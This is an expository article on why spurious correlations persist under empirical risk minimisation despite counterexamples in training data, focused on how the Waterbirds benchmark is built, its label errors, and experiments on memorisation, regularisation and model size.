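# Spurious correlations in empirical risk minimisation: why counterexamples in the data are not enough, and the Waterbirds benchmark

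## Empirical risk minimisation, spurious features and counterexamples

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not reliably where people later use the model. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass under them, and then fail on a cow on a beach. Ye, Zheng and colleagues note in their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) that the same problem has several other names, including shortcut learning, dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias.

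Adding some pictures of cows on beaches to the training data is often not enough. Many training sets already contain such exceptions, and models trained on them still fail on new pictures of the same kind. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 240 of its 4,795 training images, the background does not match the type of bird. To explain why these 240 exceptions are not enough, we start with what training minimises.

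### Minimising the average loss

Nearly all classifiers learn by the same recipe. Someone collects n examples, each an input xᵢ (say, a photograph) with its label yᵢ, and picks a loss function ℓ, which gives a number for how badly the model's output f(xᵢ) fits the label. Training then searches for the model f with the lowest average loss:

L(f) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

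This average is the "empirical risk", and minimising it is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) treats ERM as one of two basic principles for learning a function from data. ERM is justified statistically because the average loss over a large sample is a good estimate of the loss on future examples, which nobody can compute, if those examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Every training example has the same weight, 1/n, and the formula does not specify which part of the input the model should use.

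With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the model's output is a score whose sign is the prediction and whose size is the confidence. The usual choice of ℓ is then the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Cross-entropy extends this loss to more classes. The search is usually some form of gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the model's weights, each in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest.

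### Core features, spurious features and groups

The standard example of a spurious correlation, between cows and pasture, comes from a real test. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-recognition service three photographs of cows. The service labelled the cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of the two photographs taken at the seaside. Their main experiment measured how a new setting affects accuracy, using wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. A classifier erred on 19% of images from cameras it had trained on and on 41% of images from other cameras.

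A year later, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned the cow example into a thought experiment with cows and camels. Most pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, so a network can get a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. This is best read as an illustration, though later papers often describe it as an experiment that somebody ran.

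In this example the animal's shape is the core feature, one that determines or reliably indicates the label wherever people use the model. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give an example that is spurious only in the statistical sense. The tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, but their correlation is stable, so a model could safely predict one from the other. In the machine-learning papers they reviewed, very few authors relied on a causal definition. Most judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it generalised, whether a human would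 use it, or whether it did harm. The literature on Waterbirds is mainly about generalisation.

To measure reliance on the background, researchers sort examples into groups. A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, suppose that 95% of cow images have grass in them and 95% of camel images have sand. With 500 photographs of each animal, that gives four groups:

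| Group (label, background) | Photographs | Accuracy of a background-only rule | Accuracy of an animal-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | 475 | 100% | 100% |
| Cow, sand | 25 | 0% | 100% |
| Camel, sand | 475 | 100% | 100% |
| Camel, grass | 25 | 0% | 100% |

Cows on grass and camels on sand are the majority groups, in which the correlation holds. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups, and each of their 50 training photographs is a counterexample to the background rule.

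Average accuracy hides the difference between the two rules. On new photographs with the same mix of groups, the background rule scores 95%. It scores 50% on a test set with equal numbers from each group, and 0% on one with only cows on sand and camels on grass. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on, is 0% for the background rule on all three test sets. If future data are any mixture of the known groups, average accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used the same reasoning in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the paper that introduced Waterbirds, to reduce the worst case over all mixtures to the worst single group. Their standard ERM model reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% on the worst group.

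### Three situations that look alike

On the cow and camel data, the background rule misclassifies 50 in every 1,000 photographs, and the animal rule misclassifies none. The animal rule also does better on logistic loss. A classifier that uses only the background gets its lowest possible average loss by giving the more likely animal a probability of 95%. That loss is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.20. A classifier that uses the animal can bring its average loss arbitrarily close to zero by raising its confidence. The few counterexamples should therefore be enough for minimising the average loss to lead to the animal rule, but training often produces a different classifier.

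Part of the confusion is that the same failure can arise in three situations, and only one of them is really a puzzle.

Suppose the training data contain no counterexamples, so every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can then fit the data equally well by recognising the animal or the background. If the background is also simpler to learn, gradient descent can be expected to learn it first and not go on to learn the animal. In principle, more varied data would fix this.

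Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from images of handwritten digits so that the training data contain counterexamples to the spurious feature, colour, but the core feature, the digit, is noisy. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the final label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. If the two sets are equally large, colour alone gives the right label for 85% of the images and the digit alone for 75%. When the two point to different labels, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate possible classifier for these training data relies on colour. In the test set, colour matches the label only 10% of the time, so that classifier's accuracy falls from 85% to 10%.

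The spurious feature here carries information that the core feature lacks, so the model's use of it is not a training failure. Even a perfect optimiser with unlimited data from the same source would use it. The same would be true of cows and camels if many of the animals were too blurred to recognise, since grass would then provide extra evidence that the animal is a cow.

When the training data contain counterexamples and the core feature fully determines the label, the spurious feature adds no information once the core feature is known. The best predictor for the training distribution then ignores the spurious feature, and it is also the best predictor for every other mixture of the groups. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, put Waterbirds in this class because the bird's body determines the label. So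 do Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, who point out that earlier explanations mostly assumed either that the core feature was only partly informative or that the spurious feature was a perfect predictor and simpler to learn. Neither assumption holds for an ideal Waterbirds, so a mathematical result that assumes a noisy core feature does not automatically explain what happens there. Real photographs may fall somewhere between the noisy and fully informative cases, because a bird can be tiny, half hidden or wrongly labelled.

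### Memorising the exceptions

A model can also reach zero training loss without learning the animal rule. It can use the background for the 950 majority photographs and fit the other 50 one by one, using details peculiar to each, such as a fence post or an odd shadow. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, call this "memorizing" the minority examples. The memorized details don't help with new examples from the same group, so the model labels a new photograph of a cow on sand as a camel.

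A model needs capacity to memorise examples. An overparameterised model has enough to fit every training example exactly, and modern image networks are generally overparameterised. In such a model, the good and bad solutions can both reach zero average training loss, so the loss cannot be used to tell them apart.

A small simulation in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect. Each input had a core feature, a spurious feature that matched the label 90% of the time, and, in one version, random values unique to that example. The spurious feature was five times larger in scale, so gradient descent picked it up first. Without the random values, the remaining errors were all on counterexamples, and the model could reduce them only by shifting weight onto the core feature. It ended up classifying new minority examples correctly. With the random values,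 the model used them to fit the counterexamples, and the training loss went to zero without that shift. At least in this toy setting, a model can recover from an early preference for the spurious feature unless memorisation removes the errors that would have corrected it.

This can happen even when the model is not overparameterised. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples, which gave it too few weights to fit arbitrary labels on all of them. With the help of a core feature that predicted the label perfectly, the model still reached 100% training accuracy, but it scored below 40% on test data with the correlation reversed. Only about 100 of the training examples were counterexamples, and 300 weights are more than enough to memorise them.

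### The margin, and where gradient descent goes

If several classifiers all fit the training data, something other than the loss must determine which one training produces. For linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of the input features, the result is known precisely and depends on the margin.

Each photograph can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper, with cows on the right, camels on the left, grass at the top and sand at the bottom. The dots sit at the four corners of a square. Most are at the top right (cows on grass) or the bottom left (camels on sand), with a few at each of the other two corners. A linear classifier is a straight line that divides the sheet into a "cow" side and a "camel" side. A vertical line down the middle uses only the animal. A slightly tilted line can still separate cows from camels, but it also uses the background.

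The margin of a line is its distance to the closest dot, and the max-margin classifier is the separating line with the largest margin. In this drawing that line is vertical, because tilting it towards the background rule would bring it closer to the cows on sand and the camels on grass. Nagarajan and colleagues used this four-point dataset to show why reliance on the background is puzzling. The max-margin line stays vertical however many majority examples are added, because it depends only on the positions of the dots. But the drawing has only two dimensions, so it can't represent details such as fence posts and shadows. Real images have thousands more dimensions in which one example can differ from the rest.

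An equivalent definition, more useful for the mathematics, is the shortest weight vector w for which y·f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example. The distance from a dot to the line is y·f(x)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the shortest weights give the widest margin. We can then ask whether using the core feature takes larger weights than using the background and memorising the exceptions.

Gradient descent tends towards this classifier, even though the margin does not appear in the ERM formula. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Their proof covers linear models with the logistic loss, on data that some linear classifier separates perfectly, and it holds from any starting point if the step size is small enough. The logistic loss never reaches zero, and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, multiplying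 a separating classifier's weights by a large constant lowers the loss without changing any predictions. So the weights keep growing, while their direction converges. As the weights grow, the loss on each example shrinks exponentially with its score, until almost all of the remaining loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary, which therefore determine the direction.

The theorem has limits that matter for Waterbirds. Convergence is extremely slow. The distance to the max-margin direction typically shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving the distance left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. Other optimisers, such as the widely used Adam, can tend towards different solutions. The result also covers a layer of a deep network only in a restricted setting, so it can guide expectations about whole networks but does not prove how they behave.

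Researchers usually consider this tendency helpful. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, uses it to explain why models that fit their training data perfectly can still do well on new data, since classifiers with large margins have mathematical guarantees on their error. But the standard guarantees cover only average error on data like the training data. A classifier can satisfy them and still misclassify every cow on sand, because cows on sand are only 2.5% of the photographs.

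## How Waterbirds was built and what it measures

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds so that they could control how often a bird appears on a misleading background. They started from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph comes with a segmentation mask that marks the bird's pixels.

### From 200 species to four groups

Waterbirds reduces the 200 species to two labels. A bird is a waterbird if it is a seabird (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin or tern) or a waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot or Pacific loon). Every other species is a landbird. Each image shows a bird cut out along its mask and pasted onto a scene from Places, a database of scene photographs. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo forests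 or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water scenes and 95% of landbirds appear on land scenes. The remaining 5% of each appear on the other kind of scene.

*ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting group sizes in all three parts of the dataset:

| Group (bird, background) | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird, water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
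| Waterbird, land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird, water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Some papers attach the training counts to the wrong groups. For example, *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water and 56 as the number of landbirds on water. The error is probably in the text, not the data. It is easy to miss because the swapped counts still give the expected 95/5 ratio. A safer check is whether landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about three to one, as they should because most CUB species are landbirds.

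The imbalance between the two classes also makes a land background more informative than a water background. The 95% is the share of each bird type that has the matching background, but a classifier that relies on the background must predict the bird type from it. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 98.4% show a landbird, while only 85.2% of the 1,241 with a water background show a waterbird. A land background is therefore much stronger evidence of the bird type, but it suggests the wrong class for the 56 waterbirds on land. The rarity of waterbirds, as well as the misleading background, helps explain why this group usually has the lowest accuracy.

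### Balanced test sets and a reweighted average

Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official split between training and test photographs, and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation, which is used to choose settings such as the learning rate. In the validation and test sets, they gave half of each class a land background and half a water background. The classes remained unequal in size, with landbirds making up 78% of the test images.

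Sagawa et al. balanced the backgrounds in the validation set to get enough examples of the rare groups. With the training proportions, the set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133, and one more mistake would lower the measured accuracy on them by seven percentage points. They warned, however, that a typical project would split its validation set off from the available training data, so the set would be skewed too. Worst-group scores from models tuned on such a skewed split are not directly comparable with the usual ones, and tuning on the standard, balanced split already uses knowledge of the groups.

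Since the test set has a different mix from the training set, Sagawa and colleagues do not report plain test accuracy as their average. They measure accuracy on each test group and weight the four results by the groups' shares of the training set:

average = (3,498·a₁ + 184·a₂ + 56·a₃ + 1,057·a₄) / 4,795

Here a₁ to a₄ are the test accuracies on the four groups, in the order of the table. The weighted average estimates the model's accuracy on new data with the same group proportions as the training set. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, so raising their accuracy from 60% to 100% would add less than half a percentage point to the average.

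Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report plain test accuracy instead of the reweighted average because the training set in some of their experiments has no minority groups. The usual weights would then be zero for the groups they wanted to study. A model with 99% accuracy on both majority groups and 60% on both minority groups has a reweighted average of 97% but a plain accuracy of just under 80%.

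### What a background-only classifier would score

A classifier that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for every water scene and "landbird" for every land scene, would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. On the test set, it would score 100% on landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and 0% on the other two groups. Its plain test accuracy would be 50%, its reweighted average 95.0%, and its worst-group accuracy 0%.

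An even cruder classifier, which ignores the image and always predicts "landbird", scores 76.8% on the training set and 77.8% on the test set. Its overall test accuracy is much higher than the background rule's, but its worst-group accuracy is also 0%.

The ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classifies 60.0% of waterbirds on land, its worst group, so it must use the bird to some extent. Yet its average accuracy of 97.3% is only 2.3 points above that of the background rule.

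### How precise worst-group accuracy is

The test set contains 642 waterbirds on land. If a model's true accuracy on such images is p, its measured accuracy on n of them varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.60 and n = 642, this is √(0.24/642), or about 1.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval around a measured 60% runs from about 56% to 64%. At 90% accuracy, the standard deviation is 1.2 points and the interval extends about 2.3 points either way. If the test set had the same group proportions as the training set, it would contain only about 68 waterbirds on land, and the standard deviation at 60% would be 5.9 points.

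Sagawa and colleagues report standard deviations of this kind for tuned models. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM (standard deviation 1.9), 88.0% for reweighting (1.3), and 91.4% for group DRO (1.1), which minimises the loss of the worst group. The gap between ERM and the other two is far too large to be chance. The 3.4-point gap between reweighting and group DRO is about two standard deviations if the errors are independent. The evidence for that gap may be somewhat stronger, because both models were tested on the same images and probably misclassified many of the same ones.

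Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to fall slightly below the true value, because it is the minimum of four noisy measurements. This bias hardly matters for ERM, where one group is clearly the worst, but it can matter for a model with nearly equal accuracy on all four groups.

The formula covers only chance variation in which birds are in the test set. Differences in training can have a much larger effect. Roder and Schweighofer also trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM from pretrained weights, and got 74.9% on the worst group, with a spread of 3.3 points over five runs. That is 15 points above the 60.0% of Sagawa and colleagues. One difference is that Sagawa and colleagues trained for a fixed 300 passes through the data, while Roder and Schweighofer picked the stopping point by plain validation accuracy, in which the minority groups count for half. The improvement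 a paper reports over ERM therefore depends heavily on which ERM result it uses as the baseline.

### Other versions of the dataset

Because the backgrounds are pasted in, anyone can strengthen, weaken or remove the correlation. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) identifies the standard version by its download file, waterbird_complete95_forest2water2. *AIM* (2025) describes another widely used version, Waterbirds-100%, in which every training bird has the matching background.

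Kirichenko and colleagues made their own versions of Waterbirds with correlations of 50%, 95% and 100% and trained an ERM model on each. Worst-group accuracy on test images with pasted scenes was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. Roder and Schweighofer deleted the 240 counterexamples from the standard training set, leaving 4,555 images, and their ERM model scored 33.4%. Both experiments show that counterexamples help a lot, even though they do not solve the problem. However, the 100% versions test a different question from the standard one, because it is unsurprising that a model fails when its training data has no counterexamples.

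*Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) split the dataset into two tasks, one with 36 seabird species against 36 landbird species and one with 9 waterfowl species against 9 other landbird species. Each task has two training sets with different correlations, so a method can compare them to identify the unstable feature.

This control over the data is the main advantage of the artificial design. Researchers know the spurious attribute of every image and can produce as many test examples of a rare group as their supply of bird images allows. Sagawa and colleagues could not produce extra examples for their other datasets, which consist of existing photographs and text.

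Because the images are composites, the light and scale of the bird may not fit its surroundings, a landbird can appear to hover over open sea, and an imprecise mask can leave a rim of the original background around the bird. Pasted scenes can also cause errors unrelated to a learned correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one model only on birds against plain grey, so this training could not teach it a link between scene and label. It reached 95.5% worst-group accuracy on grey test images but only 75.2% on the pasted ones. The network's earlier pretraining on ordinary photographs may have contributed to this 20-point drop, but the result is still a reason not to treat every error on a minority group as proof that a model learned the background rule from Waterbirds.

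The training set also has few counterexamples. Judging by the image counts, about 46 of the 200 species are labelled as waterbirds, so the 56 training images of waterbirds on land average little more than one per species. The labels are also coarse, because "waterbird" covers puffins, pelicans and mallards, which have no single obvious visual feature in common, and "land" means only forest. Good accuracy on all four groups therefore doesn't show that a model could recognise a waterbird on other kinds of land, such as a gull in a car park.

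In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used CUB photographs with their natural backgrounds instead of pasted ones, and had a vision-language model label each background as land or water. They built the set to check corrections to multimodal language models, so its scores are not comparable with those on Waterbirds.

### Landbirds with the wrong label

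The Western Wood-Pewee, Eastern Towhee and Western Meadowlark are landbirds, but the standard dataset labels them as waterbirds. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) traced the error to similar species names and released a corrected version. All three names contain "tern", and terns are on the seabird list, so a simple text search would have matched them.

The three mislabelled species are 1.5% of CUB's 200 species but probably make up about 7% of the test "waterbirds". CUB averages 30 training and 29 test photographs per species, so about 87 of the 1,284 test "waterbirds" are probably landbirds, including about 43 of the 642 on land. A classifier that identified every bird correctly and ignored every background would therefore score only about 93% on "waterbirds" on land. A network can score higher by learning the three species as exceptions, because their labels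 are wrong in the same way in training and test.

An estimated 72 training images have the wrong label, and about 68 of these show landbirds on water that the dataset labels as waterbirds. Adding the 184 correctly labelled landbirds on water gives a total of roughly 252. By this estimate, more than a quarter of the landbirds that should contradict the background rule support it instead. The species still determines the label, as the puzzle requires, but the rule a network must learn is less natural than "waterbird or landbird".

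Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, encountered the effect when they made a harder version of the dataset, called Shifted Waterbirds. Its training waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, and its test ones are all seabirds. Group DRO scored higher on the worst group in this version (91.7%) than in the original (90.6%), because they had corrected the labels of the three species only in the new version. After they corrected the original too, group DRO reached 94.1% there, which was higher than on Shifted Waterbirds, as expected.

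The 3.5-point difference from that correction is larger than the gaps between many of the remedies that papers compare on Waterbirds. Jo and colleagues list five methods that use group labels, all with worst-group accuracies between 89.2% and 90.8% on the original labels. With a sampling error of about 1.2 points, these figures are too close to rank the methods. They may also be near the highest accuracy possible with the original labels, since Kirichenko and colleagues got 91.9% from plain ERM when the background carried no information about the bird.

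The wrong labels are still in use. The species table of Wang and colleagues, from October 2026, lists all three birds under "water". The labels are simple to correct because the copy of Waterbirds on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, records each image's species, label and background. CUB itself also has species errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) used corrected labels to make a version called CUB++, and dropped 119 training and 133 test images whose true species was not among the 200. Most of these errors should be harmless for Waterbirds, because confusing one gull with another does not change the label.

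## Training experiments: what standard training does with the counterexamples

Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds in 2019 and trained a ResNet-50 on it with plain ERM as a baseline for group DRO. They started from pretrained weights and trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training set), with batches of 128 images, a fixed learning rate of 0.001 and no data augmentation (altered copies of the images). They also kept the usual weak L2 penalty, which adds λ‖w‖² to the loss to discourage large weights, with λ = 0.0001.

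The trained network classified all 4,795 training images correctly, including the 240 counterexamples, so a failure to fit the training data does not explain its 60.0% accuracy on new waterbirds on land.

### Errors by group

Sagawa and colleagues gave the test error for each group in their conference slides:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 5% | 40% |
| Landbird | 21% | 0.4% |

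On the wrong background, the network's error rises by 35 percentage points for waterbirds and by about 21 points for landbirds. The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so the birds themselves should be about equally hard to recognise on either one. A shortage of birds to learn from is not the main problem, because the network had 3,682 landbirds in training and almost never misses one on land, yet it calls one in five a waterbird when the background is water. Class imbalance probably explains a smaller part of the pattern, the difference between 5% error for waterbirds and 0.4% for landbirds on matching backgrounds.

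The two other datasets in the 2019 paper gave similar results. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to say whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender, because few of the men are blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so the presence of these words is the spurious attribute. The smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. In these pairs, the second sentence follows from the first despite containing such a word. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model.

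On both CelebA and MultiNLI, ERM reached 99.9% training accuracy even on the worst group. Worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI, against averages of 94.8% and 82.5%. CelebA's smallest group has about 25 times as many training examples as the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy is lower on CelebA. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a large absolute number of counterexamples is evidently not enough. You et al. also observed a larger gap between training and test accuracy in minority groups than in majority groups.

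### Two regimes of failure

A natural remedy for memorisation is to stop the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues tried this in two ways. They raised the L2 penalty to λ = 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, and in a separate experiment they stopped training early, after one epoch for the image datasets and three for MultiNLI. The ERM accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

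| Dataset and training | Average, training | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 300 epochs | 100.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 97.6 | 95.7 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Waterbirds, 1 epoch | 86.2 | 93.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| CelebA, 50 epochs | 100.0 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 95.7 | 95.8 | 40.4 | 37.8 |
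| CelebA, 1 epoch | 91.3 | 94.6 | 14.2 | 25.0 |
| MultiNLI, 20 epochs | 99.9 | 82.5 | 99.9 | 65.7 |
| MultiNLI, 3 epochs | 91.5 | 82.8 | 78.6 | 66.0 |

With plain ERM, the remedy made things worse on both image datasets. Under the strong penalty, the Waterbirds network correctly classified only 20 of the 56 training waterbirds on land, and after one epoch only 4. These networks neither memorise the counterexamples nor learn from them. Misclassifying 36 of the 56 lowers average training accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points, so a network that cannot fit every training example can fail on this group with little increase in the average loss.

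So ERM fails in two ways. A network trained to convergence fits the counterexamples but generalises poorly from them, with a 40-point gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group. A constrained network does badly on the worst group even in training, and the gap is much smaller: 14 points under the strong penalty and less than one point after a single epoch. Both failures occur with average test accuracy above 93%, so someone who sees only the test result could easily confuse them.

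The comparison is imperfect. The strong-penalty runs also used a much lower learning rate, 0.00001, because higher ones made training unstable. After one epoch, average accuracy is lower on the training set than on the test set, probably because the training figure includes predictions from early in the epoch. MultiNLI hardly fits the pattern, since stopping early cut worst-group training accuracy by 21 points but left test accuracy almost unchanged.

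The Waterbirds rows also show that the network did more than memorise the counterexamples. Between the first epoch and the 300th, test accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 6.7% to 60.0%, so the network must have learned something about birds that carries over to new images, though much less than its perfect training score suggests.

The method in *Just Train Twice*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, first trains an ERM network for a limited time and collects the training images it still gets wrong. On Waterbirds, this set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Their figures imply that the network also misclassified roughly 38% of landbirds on water, 13% of waterbirds on water and 0.1% of landbirds on land. The groups rank in the same order as in the fully trained network's test errors above. But waterbirds on water far outnumber the counterexamples, so they made up about half of all the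 errors. An image that ERM is slow to fit may therefore just show a bird from the rarer class, rather than a counterexample to the background rule.

### Model size

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues varied model capacity directly by changing the model's size. Their best-known result uses a reweighted loss rather than plain ERM. Each example's loss is divided by its group's share of the training data, so that all four groups count equally. Errors on the 56 waterbirds on land therefore raise the training loss much more than they would under plain ERM.

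For CelebA they trained a small network, ResNet-10, and varied its width (the number of channels in its layers) from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they trained only a logistic regression. They passed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, multiplied the resulting features by a random matrix, set negative values to zero, and fitted the regression to the output. They varied the model's size by changing the number of random projections from 1 to 10,000.

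On both datasets, larger models had lower average test error but higher worst-group test error. The narrowest CelebA network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training set and 25.6% on the test set. Networks wide enough to reach zero training error had worst-group test errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 projections and a worst-group training error of 17.7%. Among models with zero training error, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

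With plain ERM on the same models, size made little difference to worst-group error, which stayed above 50% on CelebA and was about 44% on Waterbirds, while the average error fell to 4.6% and 4.2% respectively. This fits the two regimes, in which small models trained on the plain loss do badly on the minority groups because they neglect them, and large models do badly because they memorise them. Reweighting the loss prevents the neglect but not the memorisation, so only the small models improve. On Waterbirds, reweighting barely helps models large enough to fit all the training data, with a worst-group error of 42.4% at best against about 44% for ERM.

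A strong L2 penalty had a similar effect to shrinking the model. Among reweighted Waterbirds models with 10,000 projections, those with the lowest worst-group error were strongly penalised and did not fit all the training data. ERM models did badly at every penalty strength from 10⁻⁹ to 100. With a strong enough penalty, the largest reweighted models seemed to do better than the small ones on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA. The harm therefore seems to come from fitting every training example rather than from the number of weights itself.

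### Simulations with adjustable noise

Real images differ in many ways, so Sagawa and colleagues also built artificial data in which they could set the size of the minority groups and the noise in each feature. Each of the 3,000 training examples had 100 core numbers, scattered around the label (+1 or −1), and 100 spurious numbers, scattered around the spurious attribute (also +1 or −1). In the basic version, the attribute matched the label in 90% of examples, and the noise variance was 100 for the core numbers and 1 for the spurious ones. They again trained logistic regressions on random projections, using the reweighted loss.

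The simulation reproduced the pattern from the image datasets. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the data, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. These large models fitted both the majority and minority examples in training, but did very well on new majority examples and badly on new minority ones.

Sagawa and colleagues then ran a control in which they replaced the spurious numbers with noise centred on zero, which carried no information about the attribute. Larger models no longer did worse, and an overparameterised model had the lowest worst-group error. So excess capacity does harm when there is also a spurious feature that lets the model fit most of the data, but it doesn't cause the failure on its own.

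Two properties of the data determined how much harm it did:

- **Share of majority examples.** Increasing this share raised the worst-group error of small and large models alike, but the harm from extra size grew with it. When all groups were the same size, the overparameterised models did better than every smaller one.
- **Relative noise.** Making the spurious numbers less noisy, with the core numbers unchanged, hurt large models but had little effect on small ones. Small models had the advantage only when the spurious numbers were at least as clean as the core ones.

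Increasing the model's size hurt only when the majority share was high enough and the spurious feature was clear enough relative to the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many examples a model has to memorise. In the basic version, the average of an example's 100 core numbers has a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of ±1, so a classifier that uses only the core feature gets about 16% of examples wrong. It would have to memorise roughly 480 of the 3,000 training examples to fit them all, while a classifier that uses the spurious feature would have to memorise only the 300 minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training tends towards the solution that requires less memorisation, and they prove a version of this for a simpler linear model.

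As in Colored MNIST, the core feature here is noisier than the spurious one, so under the plain loss a good classifier should use the spurious feature, which gives 90% accuracy against 84% for the core feature. The reweighted loss counts all groups equally, so the spurious attribute carries no information about the label, and the best possible classifier ignores it and gets about 16% wrong in every group. The large models' 55% is therefore a failure to generalise. However, the explanation based on counting memorised examples depends on the noise, because with a noise-free core feature, as in an ideal Waterbirds, there would be nothing to memorise.

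The failure can occur even without a noisy core feature. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports it in a simulation much like that of Bayat and colleagues, with 1,200 features of pure noise and a spurious feature four times larger in scale than the core feature. A classifier using only the core feature would have misclassified about one example in 10¹¹, yet the ERM model memorised the minority examples and did poorly on new ones. Here the spurious feature had the advantage because of its larger scale, not because it was clearer than the core feature.

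### Later results on model size

Later experiments do not support the general rule that larger models rely more on spurious correlations, which is how the 2020 result is sometimes summarised. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) used plain ERM to train BERT language models and image networks from the ResNet, VGG and MobileNet families, varying depth and width. Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. Among pretrained models, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 cut worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Size had almost no effect on CelebA or in models trained from random weights.

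This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that plain ERM models did not get worse with size. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-projection experiment on Waterbirds with plain ERM, worst-group error fell at first and then stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 projections. The improvement in pretrained networks is new, but size may not be its cause, because larger pretrained networks also start with better features. Networks trained from random weights did not improve with size, which suggests that the better features are responsible.

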